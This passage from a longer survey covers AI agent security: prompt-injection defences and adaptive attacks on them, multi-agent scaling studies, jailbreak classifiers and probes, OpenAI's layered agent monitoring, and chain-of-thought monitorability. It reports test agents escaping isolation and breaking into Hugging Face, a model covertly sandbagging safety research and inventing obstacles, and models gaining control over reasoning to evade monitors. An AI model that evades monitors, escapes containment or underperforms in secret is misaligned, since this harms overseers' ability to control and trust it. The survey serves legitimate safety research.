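Two of the tests are also not independent enough to count separately. Li and colleagues' AgentDojo results for Llama 3.3 70B match those of He and colleagues to within about 0.2 points for one defence after another, although the two papers describe different sets of attacks.

AgentDojo's grading is sometimes wrong. Costa and colleagues found that it counted some attacks as successful even though the rules had blocked the action. It can also count a lucky guess as a success. One banking task asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o treated a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large and changed the password without reading the description, and AgentDojo recorded a success. Costa and colleagues also labelled as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company would have to guess which data attackers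 will use, and would either miss some or label too much and lose more performance.

Most of the models tested are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones should write better plans, which would reduce CaMeL's losses, but tests on GPT-4o-mini don't show by how much.

The largest distortion probably favours the designs that lose less performance, because most of the tests use fixed attacks written without any particular defence in mind, while real attackers adapt. He and colleagues let an automated attacker try each of 61 AgentDojo cases up to 200 times, using feedback from the defence. Two methods that detect attacks, PromptArmor and MELON, had stopped every fixed attack on those cases with Gemini. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 30 percent of cases against PromptArmor, 82 percent against MELON and 7 percent against AttriGuard. The test didn't include CaMeL, although resistance to adaptive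 attacks is the main reason to accept its loss of performance.

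## Experiments comparing teams of models with a single model

CaMeL and similar designs split an agent to keep hostile text away from the part that takes actions. Developers more often build teams of models because they expect a team to outperform a single model. Tests of such teams cover many more kinds of tasks than the security tests do, and the results range from large gains to large losses.

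### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs, giving each the same instructions, tools and computing limits:

- A single agent does everything in one loop.
- In an independent team, agents work separately, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
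- In a decentralized team, the agents debate as equals until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents also message one another.

The experiments tested these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and with eight models on two more, because Anthropic had retired one of the models. There were 260 configurations in total. The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much a team with or without a central check changed it.

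| Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The centralized team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, while the independent team cut the success rate in planning from 56.8 to 17.0 percent. The average relative change over all teams and tasks was −0.3 percent, which does not predict the effect on any particular task.

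Financial analysis can easily be split into separate tasks. To assess a merger, one agent can read regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effects on operations. The orchestrator can then work from their findings alone. A single agent worked through the same material one part at a time and covered none of it in depth.

The planning tasks come from Minecraft, and each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, leaving the only necessary step to a third. The merger task meets Simon's condition for dividing a system with little loss, which is that the parts interact weakly, but the wall task does not.

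### Why teams lose performance

Coordination uses up the budget. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, the centralized team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every design, which leaves about 670 per turn for the single agent and 170 for the centralized team. They fit the number of turns to

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

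where *n* is the number of agents, so ten agents would need about 157 turns. From this they conclude that each agent has too little left to think with once a team grows beyond three or four. In their own test of larger teams, however, an older Google model did best with seven agents.

The budgets were only roughly equal. The single agent and the centralized team succeeded about equally often, but the single agent had three times as many successes per token. So the centralized team must have used about three times as many tokens in total, even if both used the same number of reasoning tokens.

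Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. A capable agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, while the messages cost just as much. In the fitted model, apart from a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, or about 45 percent success. But the uncertainty around 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself could move the threshold from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it.

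The 45 percent rule predicted the right direction for 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark in software and command-line work. It failed for OpenAI's models in financial analysis, where a single agent already scored 46.5 percent and a centralized team scored 79 percent. Kim and colleagues call the 45 percent ceiling their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes both of their stricter statistical tests is a different one, which shows only that teams also do well on tasks a single agent finds easy. Because the study used only six benchmarks, the ceiling may partly reflect which tasks happened to be divisible.

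Kim and colleagues estimated from logs that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These factors measure the extra work that failures between agents caused, not the number of wrong answers. An independent team passes one agent's wrong figure straight into the final answer, whereas an orchestrator can first compare it with the other findings. On average, the independent team failed on 63.0 percent of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, which failed on 53.4 percent. The centralized team failed on 53.7 percent, about as often as the single agent.

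More coordination can reduce some errors but add others. With an orchestrator, agents forgot earlier information at a rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for a single agent. Misread messages and conflicts over who should do what caused errors at a rate of 12.4 percent in the hybrid team, compared with 1.8 percent in the centralized team.

Kim and colleagues also argue that teams do worse when a task involves many tools, because splitting the budget leaves each agent too little to handle them. Their data support this only weakly. Office work had the most tools, 16, and teams there did between 11 percent worse and 6 percent better than a single agent. Teams did far worse on planning, which had only four tools. The coefficient behind the claim also seems to point the other way. The interaction between efficiency and number of tools is negative, and the single agent is the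 most efficient design, so its advantage should shrink as the number of tools grows.

The fitted model explained only about 37 percent of the variance in success rates (R² = 0.373) on configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing. A simpler model that used only the ability of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of overhead, duplication and errors add almost nothing. One reason is that Kim and colleagues assigned each design a single value for each measure and used it on every benchmark. This gave them only five sets of values, which are too few to separate one mechanism from another.

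The model is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five designs for 87 percent of the held-back configurations, compared with 20 percent by chance. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the model predicted success rates much less accurately on a benchmark it had not seen.

### Coordination, extra attempts and longer thinking

A team may beat a single answer only because it makes more attempts. *PACE*, the audit of nine studies by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, splits a team's lead over one answer into three parts:

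team − one answer = (vote among *K* answers − one answer) + (vote at equal tokens − vote among *K* answers) + (team − vote at equal tokens)

Here *K* is the number of agents. The first two parts measure the benefit of extra attempts, and only the last measures coordination. In these nine studies, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that were allowed several attempts or given a matched budget. Where the studies matched a named resource, such as thinking tokens, the gap was 1.2 points.

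A vote among as many answers as there are debaters is a lenient baseline, because debaters also read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens as a debate:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

where *T* is the number of rounds and *r* is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Suppose five agents debate for three rounds, with a prompt of 400 tokens and answers of 100, so *r* is 0.2. The debate costs as much as 23 separate answers. Comparing it with a vote among five gives it more than four times the budget.

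Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies of the model debating for three rounds got 56.7 percent right, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1 percent right, using 13,982. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that debate was more than 3.5 points better. Voting on the debaters' first answers without any discussion would have saved 78 percent of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

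A simple model of persuasion in *PACE* shows how debate can make a good group worse. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right, *a* the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer in a round, and *b* the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. Then

change in *p* per round = (1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

Debate helps only while *p* is below *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 15 percent and *b* is 5 percent, that limit is 75 percent. A group that starts at 50 percent gains five percentage points in the first round, and one that starts at 90 percent loses three. This would produce a ceiling like the one Kim and colleagues report, but its level would depend on how persuadable the agents are on a particular task.

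*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matches single models and teams most strictly on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Its questions require several facts in sequence, such as where the founder of a certain company went to school. Four models answered alone and in five kinds of team, with the same limit on thinking tokens for each setup. The table gives average accuracy for the single model and three of the teams.

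| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Workers in sequence | Debate | Separate answers, chosen by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for any design to reason. At 1,000 tokens, the single model is more accurate than every team. At 10,000, debate is almost as accurate as the single model, though it needs that many tokens to get there.

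The workers in sequence are the closest match to a single model because both reason step by step, but the workers have to write down what they pass on. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single model got 124 questions right that the team got wrong. In 23 of these, the team found the right answer along the way but left it out of its final answer. The single model made the same mistake less often, in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

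Giving a team and a single model the same limit on thinking tokens can still favor the team. Gemini models often stop thinking well before they reach the limit, so a team that calls the model several times gets more reasoning out of it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 percent on the harder set of questions and the single model scored 41.9 percent. When Tran and Kiela told the single model to consider several interpretations before answering, it scored 45.5 percent, so longer thinking seems to account for more than two thirds of debate's apparent lead.

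### When dividing the work helps

Teams do better when a single model can't make good use of what it has read. Tran and Kiela replaced part of the text given to one model with random words. The single model still did better with 30 percent of the text replaced, but a team of models working in sequence clearly did better with 70 percent replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics didn't produce this reversal. Dividing the work may therefore help with badly corrupted records, but the test gives less reason to expect it to help with a cluttered inbox.

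A good division can also bring large gains, as Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found with a task they built to suit teams. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices and several investors' trades, and asks which investor could reach a target profit first. GPT-5 got 57.0 percent right by voting among five of its own answers. A team that the researchers designed by hand got 96.5 percent at a similar cost:

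1. One model turns the question into a structured list of investors, targets and rules.
2. For each investor, a second model finds the relevant prices in the tables.
3. A third model does the calculations using only those prices.
4. An ordinary program runs the steps for all the investors at once and picks the winner.

This is the strongest evidence here that a modular design can improve performance. But it doesn't isolate the benefit of using several models, because the single model had no program to organize the work or make the final comparison. Part of the gain probably comes from having software do the exact steps, which is also why the invoice agent's payer isn't a language model.

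Programs that design teams automatically did much worse. Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six of them against the same five-answer vote. On the share-price task, the largest significant gain was 6.6 points, at five times the cost. On standard benchmarks, the automatic teams often cost about ten times as much as the vote without doing better. Half of one program's final designs consisted of asking the same question three times and combining the answers. On very hard mathematics, however, teams of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did gain significantly.

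That exception complicates the idea that stronger models benefit less from teamwork. The hand-designed team also helped GPT-5 far more than it helped a weaker open model, whose score rose from 26.1 to 36.1 percent. It didn't help GPT-4o, because GPT-4o kept making mistakes in the individual steps. Teams seem to help only when the models can do each part reliably but can't yet do the whole task.

In a safety design, a module often can't see everything, so it depends on what the others pass on. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with puzzles about choosing among four candidates. Each of five agents saw four shared facts, which favored the wrong candidate, and two of six private facts, which favored the right one. One copy of the model with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time. Five copies that had to pool their facts in debate chose correctly 18.2 percent of the time, worse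 than guessing, and used 30 times as many tokens. All five agents mentioned both of their private facts in only 6 percent of the puzzles.

The model was small and the puzzle artificial, so better models may pool facts much more successfully. The result also depends on agents sharing their facts unprompted. The invoice agent's reader, by contrast, has to fill in four fields every time, which should prevent such omissions if the designer chose the right fields.

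### A three-branch design

In *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (2025), Edward Chang of Stanford divides authority among three branches, like a government. An executive model writes answers, a legislative module called DIKE holds the ethical rules, and a judicial module called ERIS challenges how DIKE applies them. Drexler's open agency model also separates proposing from criticism, but its critics evaluate plans rather than the tone of a text, as Chang's modules do.

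DIKE first places the text on a scale of emotional tone, which in Chang's example has seven levels from despair to joy. An administrator sets the acceptable range, such as levels 4 to 7. If the text falls outside that range, DIKE proposes a revision, and ERIS argues against it from the standpoint of a particular culture or context, partly to prevent excessive censorship. The two start with their "contentiousness" set at 90 percent and divide it by 1.2 before each round until it drops below 10 percent. If they can't agree, a person decides.

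These settings produce 12 rounds of rebuttal. A disputed text takes 28 statements, including opening and closing statements from both sides, and each statement requires at least one call to a model. Chang doesn't report the delay or the expense, but the procedure would suit a newspaper's comment section better than a live conversation.

The published experiments mainly test DIKE's ability to classify text. Chang used love letters because GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process hate speech. GPT-4 rewrote 54 letters in each of the seven tones and listed the emotions in the rewritten versions, and DIKE used those lists to classify 24 other letters. DIKE was 11.3 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 asked directly, a difference of about three letters. The labels treated as correct were averages of judgments by GPT-4, Gemini and five students. Chang gives no measured rate of harmful texts caught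 or harmless texts stopped for ERIS, the part meant to prevent censorship.

Chang (2024) asserts in *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* that the design preserves task performance because the executive model's weights stay the same, but did not test this. That is a reasonable argument that the model won't forget what it knows, as can happen when developers retrain a model to behave better. But users receive text that DIKE has revised, and revision can change the content. In one of Chang's examples, DIKE softens a hostile statement about immigration, keeping the number of arrivals but adding the claim that immigration brings "challenges and opportunities for all residents". An experiment would have to compare the accuracy of answers before and after revision, and count how often DIKE revises harmless ones.

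### Teams built for output and teams built for review

Apart from Chang's, these experiments test teams built for output, in which several models work together to get more answers right. A team built for review is meant to stop bad actions, and its success depends on how many it stops and how many good ones it delays. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor test of such a team. In the invented figures for the invoice agent, for example, the four-part version pays fewer genuine invoices correctly than the single model. A benchmark with no forged invoices would measure that loss but not the benefit of catching forgeries.

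Kim and colleagues' centralized team comes closest to one whose work is reviewed, but its orchestrator both assigns the work and checks it. If the orchestrator divides a task badly, no other component is assigned to catch the mistake. Its agreement with the workers is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, because they all ran on the same model in the main experiment and are likely to make the same mistakes.

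Giving the roles to different models can reduce performance. In a preliminary test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals did 2 points better. The performance loss may be much smaller when a different model is used only for review, since a reviewer doesn't have to do part of the research, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

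Models can also be poor judges of one another's work. One of the automatic designs that Jwalapuram and colleagues examined uses a verifier to choose the best of nine candidate answers. When GPT-4o was the verifier, it picked the first candidate more than 45 percent of the time. It picked one of the five candidates from later rounds of the search, which should have been improvements, less than 15 percent of the time. A firm could easily test for this bias by shuffling the candidates. Asking a reviewer to approve or reject a single proposal avoids it.

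Discussion among reviewers can remove disagreement that would have warned of an error. A firm might, for example, rely on such disagreement to decide which invoices to send to a clerk. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on multiple-choice questions, five copies of a model all gave the same wrong answer 2.4 percent of the time when they answered separately and 16.4 percent of the time after debating. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they read anyone else's.

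An experiment on review would use the same planner model in every condition and have it work alone, with a copy of itself as reviewer, or with a different model as reviewer. The planner working alone would get the same number of extra tokens to check its own work. The tasks would include both legitimate requests and ones that the system should refuse, and the experimenters would report the bad actions stopped, the false alarms and the tokens added. None of the studies of teams described here does all of this.

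### Ten thousand agents

The largest teams of 2026 are much bigger than any in these experiments. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). This shows that a very large team can do outstanding work, but not how much the teamwork contributed, because no one has published a run with a single agent or with agents that couldn't communicate.

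One agent working for the same total time would need about 100 years, so a more useful comparison would be 10,000 agents working separately. Such a group could do well in mathematics. If each agent had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 86 percent, and a proof checker could pick out the correct proof. Few other tasks have such a reliable check. For example, a firm with 10,000 business plans has no program that can identify the good one.

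The scaling formula from small teams is little help for large ones. For 10,000 agents, it predicts about 21 million turns on a task that a single agent handles in seven. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents and leave open whether larger groups can organize themselves more efficiently. A large team presumably has to limit which agents communicate with each other, and how it does so could matter more than its size.

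The Navier–Stokes result also isn't evidence that review makes a team of agents safe. The proof checker could reject a bad proof, but it did not control what the agents did while they searched. Such control matters in a large team because communication between agents can make the team both more capable and harder to contain, as happened when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How far results on older models carry over

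Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, but there is some evidence that the comparisons hold as models improve. Tran and Kiela ran several generations of Gemini without a limit on thinking. Both the single model and the workers in sequence did better with newer versions, and the single model stayed level or slightly ahead. Kim and colleagues used their fitted model to predict how teams of newer models would do at web research, and the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points on average. That error is large compared with the differences between many of the designs.

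The results for particular tasks will probably become outdated sooner. As single agents improve, they will need less help with financial analysis, where teams had their largest gain in 2025. But better models also make better modules, as happened in the share-price task when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Teams may keep their advantage on harder tasks, which would be consistent with their gains on difficult mathematics. The results from Llama 3.1 8B are the least likely to hold for newer models, particularly its failure to pool facts.

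The choice of model can matter more than the choice of team. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that GPT-5, with a vote taken over its own answers, reliably beat the most sophisticated teams of GPT-4o while using less than half the tokens. A firm that keeps an older model because its team of agents was built around that model could get worse results than it would from a single newer model.

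## Monitors, filters and visible reasoning in deployed language models

The companies behind the best-known chatbots and coding agents run one large network with separate checks around it, rather than dividing the work as CaMeL does. Companies have measured some of the drawbacks of these checks on real traffic, which the experiments on readable, compartmented and divided designs didn't do.

### Anthropic's filters

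A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each filter is a classifier, in this case a language model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic made the filters as follows:

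1. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted subjects. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers on each subject. Other software translated, paraphrased and disguised them to add variety.
3. The developers trained two classifiers on this text. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer while the model is writing it.

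After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Checking only the finished answer would be simpler, but users would see nothing until the model had finished.

With the filters, the system refused more than 95 percent of jailbreaks that the developers had kept out of training, compared with 14 percent without them. Running the system took 23.7 percent more computation, and the refusal rate on real Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. A filter of this kind either passes an answer unchanged or stops it, so it makes the system less useful for harmless requests only through false alarms. CaMeL's planner, by contrast, can also fail at a task because it can't see the data.

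The best-known result from the same paper comes from an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, none of them got all ten forbidden questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The team traced one apparent success to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. The prototype refused far more ordinary requests than the later version did, so the jailbreak result and the 0.38-point figure come from different systems.

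### Making the filters cheaper

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and answer together, because some answers look harmless on their own. The new filter was a larger model than the old output filter and took 50 percent more computation, so the team looked for ways to reduce it.

They first added a small classifier that reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to the large one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms use a little extra computation but don't cause refusals.

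They then replaced the small classifier with a probe. A language model computes thousands of internal signals for every token. A linear probe multiplies each signal by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Since the model computes the signals anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion.

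In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes 5.5 percent of them to a classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's. The table compares the four versions.

| Filters | Added computation, first version = 100 | Serious flaws found per million attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
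| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the first version added the 23.7 percent to computation that Sharma and colleagues reported, the last one adds about 0.8 percent. This estimate is rough because the versions guarded different models. Part of the saving also came from a newer classifier and more efficient software rather than from the design. Those two changes had already cut the computation by a factor of three.

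Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the earlier paper's 0.38 percent. The improvement in their own table is smaller, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, and the two intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one. Replacing the small classifier with a probe saved seven eighths of the remaining computation but added about 140 refusals per million requests, a trade-off most companies would accept.

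The gain in security is less certain than the gain in efficiency. Attackers found one serious flaw in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first version's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The attackers also faced different questions and rewards in different rounds. In the final round, nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found some universal jailbreaks for the previous version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

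The probe and the large classifier together let fewer jailbreak attempts through than either did alone. On these attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the large classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the large classifier were trained on largely the same examples, so the difference must come mainly from their inputs. Combining monitors that use different inputs is a practical way to reduce correlated failure without using a weaker model as the reviewer.

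### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) worked on requests for help with cyberattacks, a harder subject because a question about how a famous break-in worked may come from a criminal or a computer security student. Their probes read only the user's prompt, and they found that simple probes fail when the prompt is very long.

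A simple linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. If 50 tokens each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1 in a prompt of 500 tokens but only about 0.00006 in one of 900,000, roughly the length of the prompts in Google's long tests. The probe Google selected averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts would also have helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

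| Share of prompts | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attack prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

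The selected probe detects plain attacks about as well as a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost, but it is much worse at detecting disguised ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the reduction in errors. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is sensible for a product with very few attackers. A company more worried about attacks would rank the filters differently.

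The second row of the table shows that the selected probe flagged legitimate security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their classifiers did. An average false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent over all users can therefore include a much higher rate for chemists and a rate near zero for everyone else.

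Google has put probes based on this work into the public version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

### Watching agents

*AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, points out that the Anthropic and Google systems look for people misusing a model, not for a model misbehaving by itself. OpenAI's monitors do look for misbehavior by the model, and they take much more computation to run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computation used to run the monitored models, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work.

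The system has four layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes:

1. Probes read the model's internal signals and flag anything possibly worrying. The system also passes on a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes didn't flag.
2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can write and run code to do so.
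4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

This probably costs so much more than a filter for several reasons. A filter looks for a few known subjects in a single exchange, while an agent's misconduct may be a sequence of individually normal steps. Language models also do more of the reading. The most important training runs and all internal use of OpenAI's coding agent skip the probes, the cheapest part of the system, and go straight to the second layer, so the probes don't reduce the cost in those cases.

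The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson saying that the 20 percent figure reflects internal research, so it isn't a price for customers. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model with tools, and says in the model's system card that this has a "significant compute cost".

If the rate did carry over, monitoring the single-model invoice agent would add $10 to its monthly model bill of $50, while dividing it into four parts added $100. But the two measures provide different protection. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying, which may be soon enough for an agent that is slowly working its way through a network, but a false payment would have left the bank long before then.

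Work on safeguards has also delayed training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened its test environments and extended monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that the computation used to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face cost $4 million to $15 million. Leike classes these as development expense and late release, separate from lost performance, and the 20 percent figure includes none of them.

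The break-in was a failure of an outer check, the isolation that OpenAI had relied on to keep its agents off the internet during security tests. According to the news site Diario TI, the company admitted that its monitors for misbehaviour weren't running on those tests. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded actions with its current monitors. The monitors raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this replay, and its engineers knew beforehand what the monitors had to find. A real escape in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, the monitors caught it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate,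 but they show that isolation can fail more than once at a company that is trying hard to maintain it, and that a different kind of check can limit the damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also concludes that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

### Reasoning that people can read

OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on the chain of thought, which works as a readable interface inside an otherwise opaque model, though the same model both writes the intermediate results and reads them back.

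*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why a model needs this interface for difficult work. A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model with 60 layers can carry out at most 60 steps in a row before it has to produce a token. A longer chain of dependent steps has to go through the text, where a monitor can read it, but the model can leave out any step that fits within its layers. Nobody has specified what a chain of thought must contain, whereas the invoice agent's reader must fill in four fields every time.

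How much a monitor learns from the text is called monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, measures it as

share of misbehaviour caught × share of good behaviour cleared

A monitor that catches 80 percent of misbehaviour and clears 95 percent of good behaviour scores 0.76. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The researchers found that monitors with access to the model's reasoning do better than those with access only to actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

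The second finding, according to Inc. Russia's summary of OpenAI's research, is that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a more powerful one that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. With invented prices, a large model that writes 2,000 tokens at $10 per million costs 2 cents per task, while a small one that needs 12,000 tokens at $2.50 per million costs 3 cents and takes longer to answer. Easier monitoring would then raise the cost per task by 50 percent without reducing task success.

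This would be one of the more attractive trade-offs among designs that make a model more readable, since one alternative, weight-sparse training, multiplies computation by at least a hundred. But it only works for tasks the smaller model can do, and a company at the frontier will want to give its largest model the long reasoning too. A firm that answers millions of requests a day also has a strong reason to shorten the reasoning text.

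### Why the reasoning is getting less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes of declining monitorability. It uses two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can change its written reasoning on request, which the researchers call controllability. A model that scores high on both could do more of its work unseen and would have more control over what a monitor reads.

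| Stage of development | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model gets better at predicting text | It can do more without written reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes to the network's structure | It can do more without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Training on rewarded outputs | It can gain control over its written reasoning |
| Training data | More text written by other models | It can gain control over its written reasoning |

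The effect in the first row is the hardest to address. Predicting text better is the purpose of pre-training, so a developer can't avoid this effect without giving up some general ability. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link and urged every leading company to publish its own figures. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

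The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect. A model may be able to rewrite its reasoning but never do so unless asked. Inc. Russia notes that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

Still, controllability has risen very quickly. OpenAI asked models to change their reasoning in specified ways. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this could change. Some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls, with no written reasoning. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at avoiding this kind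 of monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Weaker monitoring makes other safety figures harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. The count doesn't show whether Astra behaved better, the monitors saw less of what it did, or both.

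A later case shows that the second possibility is real. When OpenAI's staff gave Astra safety research to do, they noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse and the monitors raised no alarm, according to the company's account in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. People found the problem by looking at Astra's work. The reviewer in a modular design also checks the work directly when it evaluates a proposed payment without considering how the planner arrived at it.

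### The dispute over recurrent depth

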